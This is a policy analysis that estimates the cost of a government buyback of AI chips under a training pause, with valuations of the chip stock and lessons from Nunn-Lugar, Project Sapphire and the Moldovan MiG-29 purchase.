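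These counts could be well off. They come from Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales*, where most of the 90 percent confidence intervals reach about 1.5 times in either direction from the central figure. The Nvidia counts are the firmest, because they can be compared with totals from the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation (mainly the B200 and B300) outside China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Epoch's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was much further off. Epoch recorded in March 2026 that it had cut the count from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after Amazon's disclosure.

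The dollar total, which matters most for a buyback budget, is more certain than the number of chips. If Epoch assumes too high a price for an Nvidia chip, it will also count too few of them, and the two errors roughly cancel. The Nvidia chips Epoch counts would cost $241 billion at the prices in the table. Nvidia's revenue from computing products between February 2022 and October 2025 was $263.5 billion, which includes some software, cloud services and server parts. The estimate for Nvidia chips is therefore unlikely to be much more than 10 percent too low.

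### Who would be paid

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Its central estimate for Google's TPUs is almost 4 million, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

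That is about half the 11 percent that the AI Futures Project assumes for China in 2026. The two figures measure different things, because Epoch assigns chips to the companies that own them and doesn't track where they are. A government that wanted to compel a sale would need a count by location.

Most of the leading AI laboratories would get little or nothing from a buyback. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing from cloud companies, so they could lose the hardware they depend on while the government paid the cloud companies for it. Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that these two and xAI, which owned most of its chips, together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a fifth of the stock.

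Some of the buyback money might not stay with the company that rents out the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, outside investors jointly own some data centres, and companies use others as collateral for loans. A buyback agency would have to settle with those investors and lenders before it could take the chips free of other claims.

### Why the price of an H100 gives the wrong total

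A quick way to estimate the cost is to multiply the whole stock, 20.5 million H100-equivalents, by the price of one H100. MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s works out at about $31,000 each, which gives a total of about $640 billion. That is nearly double the $340 billion that owners paid.

Part of the error is the price. Huang said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from those 4 million Hopper chips, or $25,000 each, and Epoch AI found that listed prices closer to $35,000 usually include a share of the server. But even at $25,000, the total would be over $500 billion. The larger error comes from treating old and new chips alike. One B300 costs $43,000 and does as much computation as about two and a half H100s, so each H100-equivalent costs about $17,000. An owner replacing lost computing capacity would therefore buy B300s rather than H100s at $31,000.

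A flat payment per H100-equivalent would also overpay some owners and underpay others. At $31,000, the owner of an H20 would get about $4,700 for a chip that cost $12,000. The H20 has plenty of memory, which makes it more useful for running models than its rating suggests. Google would get about $29,000 for each TPU v6e, which cost it $4,100. Chinese buyers would do worst. They paid about $45 billion for Huawei's chips and the models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. That was 13 percent of the world's spending on AI chips, but it bought only about 5 percent of the capacity. If the United States and China agreed on a common price per unit of computing, the Chinese government would be right to see it as unfair.

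The low price of Google's chips is what Google pays Broadcom, not what an outside buyer would pay for a finished TPU. If buyers paid the same per H100-equivalent for a TPU v7 as for a B300, it would sell for nearly $40,000 instead of $11,700. The actual price would probably be lower than that, because most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia hardware. There has been almost no market for TPUs, but Anthropic plans to buy large numbers of them in 2026, which should provide the first good evidence of their market price.

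### How long chips keep their value

The market value of the whole stock can be written as a sum over chips of different ages:

*Value of the stock = capacity of each age × price of the same capacity new × share of useful life left, added up over all ages*

The middle term accounts for newer chips providing more capacity per dollar. An A100 cost $12,000 in 2022. By late 2025, the same capacity in B300s cost about $5,400, so the A100 had lost more than half its value even if it still worked as well as new.

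Investors and technology companies argued about the last term in 2025 and 2026. Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, so assuming a longer life makes each year's profits look better. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Microsoft assume about six years. At the start of 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, saying that AI was making technology change faster. That same month Meta lengthened its schedule to five and a half years. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, said that the real product cycle was two to three years. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers had good reason to assume four to six years, because A100s, which it launched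 in 2020, were still in heavy use. Epoch puts a typical lifespan at three to six years.

Rental prices have supported both sides. An H100 rented for as much as $8 an hour during the 2023 shortage but about $2 to $3 by 2025, which looks like the rapid loss of value Burry had in mind. Mujtaba then reported in *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* that demand from AI companies was pushing up prices for existing GPUs in 2026. Prices for new H100s and H200s had already held up fairly well. The middle of Epoch's price range fell from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025, or roughly 9 percent a year, though the better-equipped H200 probably raised the average.

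This dispute would affect the cost of a buyback less than one might expect, because most of the chips are so new. The next table values all capacity at the B300's $17,000 per H100-equivalent. It assumes that capacity loses an equal share of that value each year and that chips shipped in the middle of the year.

| Year shipped | Capacity (million H100-equivalents) | What owners paid | Value at end of 2025, six-year life | Value at end of 2025, three-year life |
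|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | $10 billion | $2 billion | nothing |
| 2023 | 1.3 | $32 billion | $13 billion | $4 billion |
| 2024 | 5.2 | $107 billion | $66 billion | $44 billion |
| 2025 | 13.7 | $193 billion | $214 billion | $195 billion |
| Total (rounded) | 20.5 | $342 billion | $295 billion | $242 billion |

Because two thirds of the capacity shipped in 2025, halving the assumed life cuts the total by only 18 percent. The table's value for the 2025 chips exceeds what their owners paid because the table uses Nvidia's rate for Google's and Amazon's chips. Using what those two companies paid would cut the six-year total by about $50 billion.

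The length of a chip's life would matter much more if the government waited. Suppose production stopped at the end of 2025, the government bought the chips two years later, and the price of new capacity stayed at $17,000. The same chips would then be worth about $180 billion if chips lasted six years, but only about $40 billion if they lasted three. A government that believed Burry would have good reason to freeze production and delay the purchase, provided it could monitor the chips in the meantime.

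### Valuing the rent instead

A court or a buyer could also value a chip by the income it would still bring in. When an H100 rents for $2 or $3 an hour, part of that rent covers electricity, staff, the server and the building. The estimates here assume that $1 an hour is left for the chip itself, that customers use it for 7,000 hours a year, and that this income falls by a quarter each year as better chips arrive. With future income discounted at 10 percent a year, an H100-equivalent with five and a half years left is worth about $19,000, and one with two and a half years left is worth about $14,000.

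On those assumptions, the whole stock at the end of 2025 was worth about $380 billion with a six-year life and $240 billion with a three-year life. Both totals would halve if only 50 cents an hour were left over instead of $1. The range overlaps the replacement values, but this is only weak confirmation, because $1 is a guess from a wide range of reasonable figures.

All of these totals take a valuation date before any ban on large training runs has cut rents and prices.

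### Servers, buildings and power contracts

An owner who gives up chips is left with equipment designed around them. Epoch cites an estimate that a complete server with eight H100s, including networking, costs about 38 percent more than the eight chips alone. If that ratio held for the whole stock, the remaining server parts would have cost about $130 billion. It might be simpler for the government to take the entire rack.

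Buildings could cost more. By the makers' ratings, the stock of chips at the end of 2025 drew about 13 gigawatts at full load. Epoch says a data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips, which implies about 26 gigawatts of facilities. Assuming construction cost $10 billion per gigawatt, owners had spent about $260 billion on them. They would not lose all of it, because other industries want land with a large grid connection and some facilities could go back to ordinary cloud computing. Compensating owners for a third of that cost would take nearly $90 billion.

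Companies' capital spending gives a rough check on how much they spend on things other than chips. In 2025 Microsoft spent about $110 billion, Google about $90 billion and Meta $72 billion, while Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November. Epoch AI estimates that purchases from Nvidia made up about 30 percent of capital spending at Microsoft and Meta in 2024. Some of the rest was unrelated to AI, but much of it went to the buildings and equipment that chips need.

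The other items are smaller. Running 26 gigawatts for a year would take about 230 terawatt-hours of electricity, or about $11 billion at $50 a megawatt-hour. If owners had contracted to pay for that power whether they used it or not, they would owe roughly that much each year, less any income from reselling it. Disconnecting, guarding, moving and shredding 20 million chips at $500 each would cost about $10 billion. Lost business might be the largest loss of all, but it enters the budget only if Congress chooses to pay more than the law requires.

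If the government paid only for chips and their removal, the cost of buying out the chips installed at the end of 2025 would start at about $250 billion. Adding servers, a third of the cost of the buildings and two years of power contracts could bring the total to a little over $600 billion. Congress would therefore need to decide which of these costs to cover before it debated a price per chip.

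### What waiting until October 2026 adds

Sales have risen so fast that a total for the end of 2025 is already badly out of date. Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $47.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 and $115.3 billion the following year. From February to April 2026 alone, it brought in $75.24 billion, according to Mujtaba's report of the company's results. Computing products normally account for a little over 80 percent of that revenue and networking for the rest. At that share, customers bought more than $60 billion of Nvidia's AI computing hardware in that quarter.

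If sales had merely stayed at that level, buyers would have added about $180 billion of Nvidia hardware in the first nine months of 2026, plus perhaps $35 billion from other makers at their late-2025 pace. The purchase cost of the stock would then have reached about $560 billion. Scaling up the forced-sale range by the same proportion gives roughly $400 billion to $620 billion for the chips alone.

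Assuming the same flat sales, total capacity would be about 36 million H100-equivalents. Epoch finds that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), and on that trend it would have reached almost 50 million. The actual figure is probably in between, because Nvidia's revenue has been growing more slowly than that. Even on the lower estimate, each quarter of delay adds more than $70 billion to what owners have paid. A government that expected to buy chips would save more by limiting new sales early than by bargaining hard over the price of chips already sold.

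### Why a voluntary offer raises its own price

The totals so far assume that the government can buy every chip at today's market price. In a voluntary buyback, each purchase leaves fewer chips for everyone else, which raises the price the government must pay for the rest.

The size of this effect depends on how badly people want chips as they become scarce. A simple case is unit-elastic demand, in which users always spend the same total amount on chips. If the number available falls by half, the price doubles. Suppose that factories have stopped making new chips, that all chips are alike, and that owners know how many the government intends to buy. Nobody will sell below the final price. If *V* is the old value of the stock and the government buys a fraction *f* of it, the price rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), and the government pays

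*cost = V × f / (1 − f)*

| Share of stock bought | Final price compared with before | Cost compared with the old value of the whole stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1 times | 11 percent |
| 25 percent | 1.3 times | 33 percent |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 100 percent |
| 75 percent | 4 times | 300 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 900 percent |

Buying half the stock thus costs as much as the whole stock was worth at the old price. If the stock was worth $300 billion, half would cost $300 billion and 90 percent would cost $2.7 trillion. Owners who kept their chips would do just as well as those who sold, because the remaining half would also be worth $300 billion.

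A government that bought quietly, a few chips at a time, could pay the early sellers less. In the same simple case, buying half the stock would cost 69 percent of the whole stock's old value instead of 100 percent. Such a programme would probably not stay secret, because five companies own most of the chips and Congress has to approve the money.

Demand may also be more or less elastic than this. If the price rose by only about 41 percent when half the chips disappeared, half the stock would cost 71 percent of the old total. If the price quadrupled, it would cost 200 percent. Past sales don't show which is more realistic. Customers have spent far more on chips as the price of computing has fallen, which suggests that demand responds strongly to price. But AI models were becoming more useful at the same time, so buyers would have wanted more chips at any given price.

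The price would also depend on the agreement's other rules. If factories kept producing chips, the price would stay close to the cost of new capacity, because owners could order replacements. If the agreement stopped production and also banned large training runs, demand would drop. If the ban cut prices to a sixth, as in the earlier example, half of a $300 billion stock would cost about $50 billion. The most expensive course would be to stop production, leave training unrestricted, and then rely on voluntary sales. If the purchase were compulsory, American law would probably not require the government to pay for a price increase caused by scarcity it had created.

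### Buying only part of the stock

The American government could afford even the large totals. Federal spending was about $7 trillion in fiscal year 2025, so paying owners the $560 billion they had spent by October 2026 would take about 8 percent of one year's budget. In 2008 Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The government got most of that money back through repayments and by selling the assets it had bought, but it couldn't resell chips it had shredded. Buying the chips would also reduce the taxes that AI companies pay, and none of these totals includes that loss.

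A cheaper programme could concentrate on the largest sites. At the B300's price, the chips in a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost $1.7 billion new. Amazon's chips could be cheaper still. Two Amazon sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about a million Trainium2 chips running at the end of 2025, or roughly 3 percent of the world's capacity. Amazon paid about $4 billion for them, although it could reasonably argue that their market price is closer to $12 billion.

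Buying the equivalent of all the chips that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were using at the end of 2025 would have cost less than $70 billion at the B300's price. But those companies could have rented replacements from the other four fifths of the stock, and would have had a strong incentive to outbid ordinary cloud customers for them. Buying chips from the largest sites would slow the leading AI companies only if the law also limited how much computing they could rent.

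Older chips would also be relatively cheap to buy. Assuming a six-year life, all the chips shipped before 2024 were worth about $15 billion at the end of 2025, but they supplied less than 8 percent of capacity. Adding the 2024 chips brings the share to a third and the price to about $80 billion, little more than half of what the owners had paid. In a voluntary sale with production stopped and unit-elastic demand, scarcity would raise the price to about $120 billion. The owners would still have the newest two thirds of the world's capacity, including nearly all the Blackwell chips that companies would choose for training their next models.

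## How Nunn-Lugar and Project Sapphire paid for dismantlement and removal

The United States has spent billions of dollars in the past to get rid of dangerous goods it did not own. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in four new countries (Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus) that could barely afford to look after them. Over the next two decades, American money helped to scrap thousands of missiles. Most of that money paid for dismantling, and very little of it bought weapons. The few purchases were small and took place under unusual conditions, most of which would be missing if a government tried to buy AI chips from a large company or from China.

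### What the programme paid for

Congress created the Nunn-Lugar programme in late 1991 through a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Its official name became Cooperative Threat Reduction. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), it began as an emergency response to the Soviet collapse and grew into a wider effort to keep weapons away from terrorists and hostile states. The Defense Department ran the programme and helped Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan move, store and dismantle weapons. It also paid for a storage site for nuclear material and a plant to destroy chemical weapons.

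The Pentagon mostly hired contractors and supplied equipment, such as cranes and railcars, instead of sending cash. A government that gave up a missile got rid of an expensive problem but was not paid for the missile. Equipment and services are harder to misuse than cash, and the payer's contractors can see on site whether the work gets done.

By January 1994 the United States had agreed to give the four countries nearly $800 million, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1994). GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that Congress had authorised more than $6.4 billion for Nunn-Lugar and related programmes by March 2003. For fiscal year 2013 the Obama administration asked for another $519.1 million for the Pentagon's part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. Ignoring inflation, the $6.4 billion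 authorised in the first decade is about 1 percent of the $560 billion that owners had probably paid for their AI chips by October 2026.

The table lists the main entries in the official tally, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), as of 31 May 2013.

| Item | Number around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
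| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles destroyed | 906 | 906 | 906 |

The figure in the first line is less certain than the others. In a later history of the programme, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency wrote that it had destroyed 2,531 missiles and so deactivated "up to" 7,616 associated warheads. The agency seems to have calculated the warhead figure from the missiles that once carried them, and a deactivated warhead may still exist in a Russian warehouse. It is also unclear how many of these missiles Russia would have scrapped without help. START I, the arms treaty that the Soviet Union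 signed in 1991, required the elimination of many of them, but a government that can't pay for dismantling may miss its deadlines for years.

### What Ukraine received

Ukraine had nuclear warheads on its territory, Russia was going to dismantle them, and the United States wanted them out of Ukraine, which left open the question of who should pay whom. According to Pifer's (2016) history of the negotiations, Washington did not at first mind whether it took part. It joined the talks after the Russian and Ukrainian presidents failed to settle the matter at a summit in September 1993. Both sides were pleased, the Russians because they knew Washington shared their goal, and the Ukrainians because they expected a better deal with American officials in the room.

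The three presidents signed the *Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow on 14 January. Its annex set out a first exchange, to be completed within ten months. Russia would send Ukraine fuel assemblies for its nuclear power stations containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium (LEU), which reactors can burn but bombs can't use. Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Ukrainian representatives would monitor their dismantling. The United States would advance Russia $60 million, to be deducted from what the United States already owed under a separate contract for uranium from Russian warheads. Washington was therefore lending Russia money to pay Ukraine, at little cost to American taxpayers.

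Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* explains that under the full bargain, Ukraine would receive fuel equivalent to all the highly enriched uranium in the warheads it gave up. Ukraine was in effect getting its own uranium back in a form that could generate electricity but lacked the high enrichment that weapons need. Russia also wrote off part of Ukraine's oil and gas debt in return for shorter-range warheads that had left Ukraine in 1992.

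The United States paid to dismantle missiles and silos in Ukraine. It had committed $177 million to Ukraine and intended to provide another $175 million in fiscal years 1994 and 1995, according to a joint statement in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994). Most of the $352 million committed and planned was for work that left Ukraine with nothing to sell.

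As the last part of the bargain, the United States and other countries promised to give Ukraine security assurances once START I took effect and Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons. They gave these assurances in the Budapest Memorandum in December 1994. Russia, one of the signatories, seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

The parts of the deal that the parties exchanged step by step worked better than the part that depended on decades of good faith. Brookings found that they carried out the Trilateral Statement fairly smoothly, with minor problems. A country that gave up AI chips in return for a rival's promise of restraint would take the same kind of risk as Ukraine. Matching each batch of surrendered chips with a delivery would be safer. The equivalent of reactor fuel might be guaranteed time on monitored computers,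 which would let a country keep running hospitals and businesses on AI without owning hardware that could train a dangerous model.

### Where the money went wrong

The programme's most embarrassing failure was a plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, meant to turn heptyl, a toxic liquid missile fuel, into industrial solvent. Russia had a large stock of heptyl, and dismantling more missiles would add to it. In April 1995 the Pentagon hired the Thiokol Corporation to design and build equipment to convert 30,000 metric tons. The Department of Defense later counted costs that add up to $164.5 million: $94.4 million for the plant and associated shipping, $51.1 million for equipment and transport, $17.8 million for preparing a second system for another propellant, and $1.2 million for looking after the idle plant while officials decided what to do with it.

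The plant never processed any fuel. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported that Russia would not use the plant because, according to Russian officials, the fuel had gone into commercial space launches. J.D. Crouch, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress in 2003 that the affair was a "major wake-up call", according to the Acronym Institute. American officials had treated the fuel, heptyl, as waste that Russia would be glad to get rid of. Russia found a better use for it and had little reason to tell the Americans while they were still building the plant.

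After that, with the programme more than ten years old, the Pentagon tried to strengthen its contracts. Russian agencies agreed to amendments that would legally oblige Russia to use American aid for its stated purpose. Officials also drafted an arrangement giving American representatives continuous access to project sites, and provided for audits of any income from the aid. According to the Department of Defense, the Inspector General also wanted penalties for breach, but a senior official replied that these might do more harm than good politically.

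GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) found that Krasnoyarsk and a second failed project in Russia cost almost $200 million, but that the Pentagon had managed the programme better since 2003. That is about 3 percent of the $6.4 billion authorised by then for all related programmes, which is not a terrible record for work in a secretive country. Some other projects disappointed without failing. The United States built a fortified vault at Mayak, in the Urals, with room for 25,344 containers of material from dismantled weapons. It cost $309 million and was still partly empty in 2009, according to neweurasia's *Half a Ton of Uranium*, which reproduces a Washington Post article.

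Russia also kept American staff away from some of the places where they were supposed to help. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) concluded that the work needed more Russian cooperation. The Pentagon had improved security at two chemical weapons sites, but two thirds of Russia's nerve agent was still vulnerable to theft. Russia understandably wanted to protect its military secrets, but the Pentagon could not secure the material without access to it.

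Critics of the programme also worried that if the United States paid to scrap old missiles, Russia could spend the savings on new ones. Russia saved money only to the extent that it would otherwise have paid for the scrapping itself. In a July 1994 cable published by the National Security Archive (2014), the American embassy in Moscow reported that workers at Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories had gone three months without pay. A government that short of money would probably have left many old missiles where they were. The objection became stronger as Russia's finances recovered.

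Some members of Congress wanted to make the aid conditional on Russia's wider military and foreign policy. Opponents replied that Russia would refuse the money, keep its weapons and continue the same policies. The House debated the conditions at length for the 1997 budget, but the final law left them out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003).

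Russia eventually withdrew from the program. Its agreement with the United States expired in June 2013, and it would accept only a narrower replacement. Soon afterwards it ended most of the remaining work on nuclear security. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the last scorecard was dated 31 May 2013. The total on it was about 1,650 warheads short of the 2018 target. Russia was much richer by then than in 1992, so American help was worth less to it.

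### How Project Sapphire worked

Project Sapphire was the closest the United States came to a simple buyback. In 1994, the United States acquired about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, enough for 20 or more bombs by most estimates, and moved it to Tennessee.

When the Soviet Union fell apart, the uranium was left at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, which had used it to make fuel for a secret Soviet submarine project. *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova 2022) describes a plant that had lost its Russian orders and had not paid its workers for months. Kazakhstan was checking its nuclear sites at the time because it was about to join the NPT and open them to international inspectors.

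In 1993 the plant's director, Vitalii Mette, contacted Andy Weber, a diplomat at the American embassy, and indicated that he had uranium to sell, but did not say how much or how enriched it was. Many people in former Soviet countries were offering weapons and nuclear material that did not exist, and many officials in Washington thought this was another scam. In December, Mette told Weber in a note that he had 600 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Even then, officials in Washington did not act for about a month.

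In February 1994 the Americans privately asked Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, whether they could send an expert to check the uranium. He agreed on condition of strict secrecy. Elwood Gift, an engineer from Oak Ridge in Tennessee, travelled to the plant with Weber in March. According to neweurasia, they found the uranium in steel buckets and canisters, behind a door with an antique padlock. Gift took samples from a few randomly chosen containers, and on-site tests confirmed the 90 percent enrichment. He had no electronic inventory to compare the samples with. The Moscow Times' *How U.S. Tackled Uranium Transfer* reported that the plant tracked its uranium by hand in record books.

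Jeffrey Starr, a Pentagon official, led the group that decided what to do with the uranium at Ulba. The group first considered improving security there but quickly dropped the idea, according to *Project Sapphire* (Tirpak, 1995). The United States would have had to make a huge initial investment and then keep paying, because Kazakhstan couldn't afford the upkeep. Nobody would have been sure that the uranium was safe, either. Some officials preferred to send it back to Russia, but the Russian government showed no interest and may have forgotten the uranium existed.

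Russia still had a possible claim to the material, and American planes might need to cross its airspace. When American officials first asked, a junior official at Russia's atomic energy agency wanted a share of the proceeds. Vice President Al Gore then wrote to the Russian prime minister, informing him of the plan without asking for permission. Nazarbayev telephoned President Boris Yeltsin, who promised not to interfere.

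American law was another obstacle. Congress had designed Nunn-Lugar to help countries protect and destroy weapons, and the law did not specifically mention buying nuclear material and bringing it to the United States. Pentagon staff had to consult lawyers at length before they could use the money, according to the Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*. They also had to write a public environmental assessment without revealing the plan. Starr feared that thieves or hostile governments would try to reach the uranium first if they learned of it.

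President Bill Clinton approved the mission on 7 October 1994, and a team of 31 left within days. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, the team found metal, pellets, fuel rods, contaminated graphite and other material weighing about 2,200 kilograms and containing roughly 600 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need. From 14 October to 11 November, its technicians worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, to repack the contents of 1,032 containers into 448 shipping drums. Bad weather and broken aircraft then delayed them for days. The uranium left on 20 and 21 November on C-5 transport planes, which refuelled in the air on the way to an air base in Delaware. Trucks took it to the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, where it arrived on 23 November, and the Energy Department later diluted it for use in civilian reactors.

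Project Sapphire took more than a year from the first contact, even though the cargo fitted into a few planes and the government that owned it wanted to be rid of it. Buying back the 20 million AI chips in use at the end of 2025 would take a much larger organisation, but some steps would be the same. Buyers would have to check that the chips were genuine, settle other claims on them, obtain legal authority and keep outsiders away during the move.

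### What Kazakhstan got and why it agreed

Nobody outside the two governments knows exactly what the United States paid. When reporters asked, Defense Secretary William Perry declined to describe the package, beyond naming the two aid programmes that would fund it. His answer is in the transcript of the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1994). Later estimates differ by a factor of ten:

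| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Frontline's *Project Sapphire* | $10 million to $20 million in cash and goods |
| neweurasia | About $27 million |
| Manassas Journal Messenger | An undisclosed market price plus $20 million in aid |
| Time's *Arms Control* | About $100 million in cash and other assistance |

The $27 million figure comes from the most detailed of these accounts and roughly matches the one that gives a market price plus aid. That is about $45,000 per kilogram, or a little over $1 million for each bomb the uranium might have made. Tirpak guessed that Kazakhstan could have earned billions on the black market.

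The total paid for the uranium is unclear partly because some of the payment came as aid. The package included help with guarding nuclear material, export controls, patrol boats for the Caspian Sea, jobs for nuclear workers and $2 million of medical supplies. Much of this expanded existing projects, and Starr recalled a Kazakh official complaining that the Americans were offering what his country already had. Washington had also announced in February that economic aid to Kazakhstan would rise from about $91 million in 1993 to about $226 million in 1994, citing progress on economic reform (White House, 1994). Counting some of that increase as payment for the uranium can give a much higher total. A buyer that pays in aid should therefore expect disputes over which aid is new.

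Money was only part of Kazakhstan's reason for agreeing. Its government had already decided not to keep nuclear weapons, and it could not easily keep bomb material once it had joined the NPT. Kazakhs had also suffered from decades of Soviet nuclear tests. Perry called guarding the uranium "a great drain on their resources". Officials knew that Iran was aware of the plant, and a theft or an illegal sale would have ruined relations with the United States just as they were becoming valuable.

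Kassenova credits the deal to Kazakhstan's decision to give up the nuclear path, Russia's indifference, American willingness to improvise, and trust between the two governments. She does not list the price. Starr's account supports hers, since he says serious talks about the aid package began only after the uranium was in Tennessee. But Mette approached the Americans as a seller, and Kazakhstan later held out for more than the market value. Payment probably made the deal easier for Kazakhstan, which had other good reasons to make it, but $27 million would be unlikely to persuade a government that wanted a bomb.

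### Buying jets before Iran could

Three years later, the United States bought 21 MiG-29 fighters from Moldova, a small and poor former Soviet republic, mainly to keep another customer from getting them. Some of Moldova's MiG-29s could carry nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary William Cohen announced the purchase in November 1997 and said Washington had made it because Iran and other hostile states were trying to acquire such aircraft (Kozaryn, 1997, *U.S. Buys Moldovan MiG-29 Fighters*).

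The deal also covered 500 air-to-air missiles and all the spare parts at the base. In return, Moldova received cash, humanitarian aid and surplus equipment such as trucks. The governments agreed to keep the price secret, but Moldova's finance minister soon told reporters that the budget would gain $40 million. That is about $1.9 million per plane, even if the missiles and parts are counted as worthless. A new aircraft of similar ability cost about $20 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Buys Moldovan Aircraft to Prevent Acquisition by Iran*. Moldova was in a weak position to bargain because the planes were used and it could not have sold them to Iran without angering the United States.

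The Pentagon used the same legal authority it had used for the Kazakh uranium. RFE/RL reported that Congress gave the Pentagon broad power in 1993 to help destroy dangerous equipment, or to buy it when that was easier. A similar authority would be useful in a pause on AI. If a company in a country outside the agreement went bankrupt, its creditors might sell its chips to anyone. A government that already had the money and legal authority could make an offer first.

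A government that often buys dangerous goods to keep them from hostile customers may attract sellers. Any owner can mention such a customer to raise the price, and some people might acquire goods just to sell them to the government. Defense Secretary William Perry seems to have had this problem in mind in 1994. When a reporter asked whether the United States was now open for business, he called Kazakhstan's situation probably one of a kind and said that the government was not seeking to repeat it.

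### Which conditions would hold for chips

Four conditions helped the 1990s deals succeed: the buyer was rich and the seller poor, a state controlled the goods, keeping the goods cost money, and the buyer knew or could learn where the goods were. The table shows how far these conditions would hold for three possible sellers of AI chips.

| Condition | A large US technology company | China | A small state with one data centre |
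|---|---|---|---|
| Rich buyer, poor seller | No | No | Often |
| State control of the goods | No | In part | Depends on who owns the site |
| Goods that cost money to keep | Only after a strict pause | Only after a strict pause | Sooner, if power and staff are expensive |
| Known location | Yes for large sites | Mostly for large sites | Yes |

Sapphire's $27 million would buy about 1,600 H100-equivalents at the B300's price, and a single site with 100,000 would cost more than 60 times as much. The prices paid in the 1990s were low largely because the sellers were poor. Kazakhstan needed the money and the friendship that came with it. A company such as Microsoft, which spent about $110 billion on capital projects in 2025, needs neither and could afford to fight a low offer in court for years. China could also refuse, as Russia did once it had recovered, and would start from a far stronger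 position than Russia did.

The bargaining was short because Nazarbayev's government controlled the uranium, so he could allow an inspection in one conversation. To buy chips in the United States, the government would have to negotiate with five big owners, their lenders and many smaller companies, or pass a law compelling them all to sell. China's government could order its state companies to sell and put heavy pressure on private ones. A small country's government might not own the data centre. If an American cloud company had built it, the host government would have no chips to sell, but it could still ask for money in return for letting inspectors in or closing the site.

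The biggest difference between AI chips and uranium is that chips earn income. The uranium at Ulba earned nothing and needed guards. Storing it in Tennessee cost the United States almost nothing extra, because it took up only 0.11 percent of the space available at Oak Ridge. Kazakhstan and the United States could therefore both gain from moving it, even at a modest price. If an H100 rents for $2 or $3 an hour, a buyer has to replace that income. A ban on large training runs would reduce the income, while a ban on most use would make many owners glad to sell, since they might still owe rent and electricity payments. Under American law, though, they might have a claim to the pre-ban price.

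Owners may not treat old chips as scrap, as Krasnoyarsk shows. Russia put its heptyl to the one obvious civilian use, and GPUs have thousands of uses. A seller that agrees to deliver a certain number of chips next year may find by then that they are worth more in a hospital, a bank or a secret training run. The contract would need to name the individual chips, allow inspectors to see them before delivery, and set a penalty for any that disappear. The Pentagon had trouble getting Russia to accept inspections before delivery.

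Ulba was a known location only because Mette told the United States about the uranium, which American intelligence had not found. Perry admitted afterwards that he couldn't be certain there was no more of it elsewhere in Kazakhstan. The two countries have since removed or diluted another 210 kilograms of Kazakh HEU, according to The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire*. That material may not have been secret in 1994, but the first purchase did not remove all of the country's HEU. Big data centres are easier to find than buckets of uranium because they need so much power, but a seller could hand over the visible site and keep a few smaller clusters. That risk would be greater in China, where the estimates leave out smuggled chips.

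### Who would pay whom

The closest match for Kazakhstan is a small, fairly poor state with one data centre. If the site had 10,000 H100-equivalents, the chips would cost about $170 million at the B300's price per H100-equivalent, less than half of what the United States offered Ukraine for dismantling missiles. The government might accept a mixture of cash, power stations and access to computers abroad. It would also have a reason to deal quickly. A training ban elsewhere could attract companies trying to evade it, and hosting them would bring pressure from both Washington and Beijing.

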